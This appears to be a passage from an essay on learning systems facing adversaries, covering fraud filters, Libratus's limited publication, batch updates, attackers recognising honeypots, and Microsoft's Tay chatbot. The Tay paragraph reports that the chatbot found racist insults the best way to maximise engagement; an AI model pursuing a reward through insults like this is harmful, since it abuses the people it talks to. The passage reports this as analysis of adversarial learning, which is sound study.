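Companies that run fraud filters, spam filters or bidding systems face opponents who constantly change tactics, but they have reasons to publish little about it, because disclosure can help attackers evade the system and show competitors when it has done badly. Even for Libratus, a university project, Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but not the program, because people play poker for money and a company holds an exclusive licence to the technology.

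The results companies do publish are also hard to interpret. A company never finds out whether a payment its fraud filter blocked was honest, so it can't tell from its records how many good customers the filter turned away. It could estimate that number by letting through a random 1% of the blocked payments, but this would give fraudsters a small, steady chance of getting paid. Comparing a new filter on half the accounts with the old one on the rest has the same flaw as the divided park, since fraudsters can move to the half with the weaker filter.

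Lyu and Xu mention that in fraud detection, the failures people discover feed into the next version of the detector. This is learning in batches, like Libratus's nightly repairs. Somebody can check each update before it goes live, but an attack keeps working until the next update, and an attack that nobody notices never enters the data.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, learned from the public with the goal of engaging people. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that Tay discovered racist insults were the best way to do this. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. On this account, the learning worked as designed and the problem was the people who supplied the reward. Lyft's and Cursor's continuing learners have friendlier users, so their success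 is little evidence of how they would cope with users like Tay's.

Network defenders also face opponents who learn to recognize their defences. A honeypot is a fake machine or service that attracts intruders so that defenders can detect them. Du and Kiekintveld cite work by Vetterl and Clayton showing that an attacker can recognize many common honeypots from small differences in how the honeypots follow network protocols. Tests against a simulated attacker that always falls for the honeypot would not reveal this weakness. The defender of a live network may miss it too, because an intruder who recognizes the honeypot and avoids it leaves no trace there.
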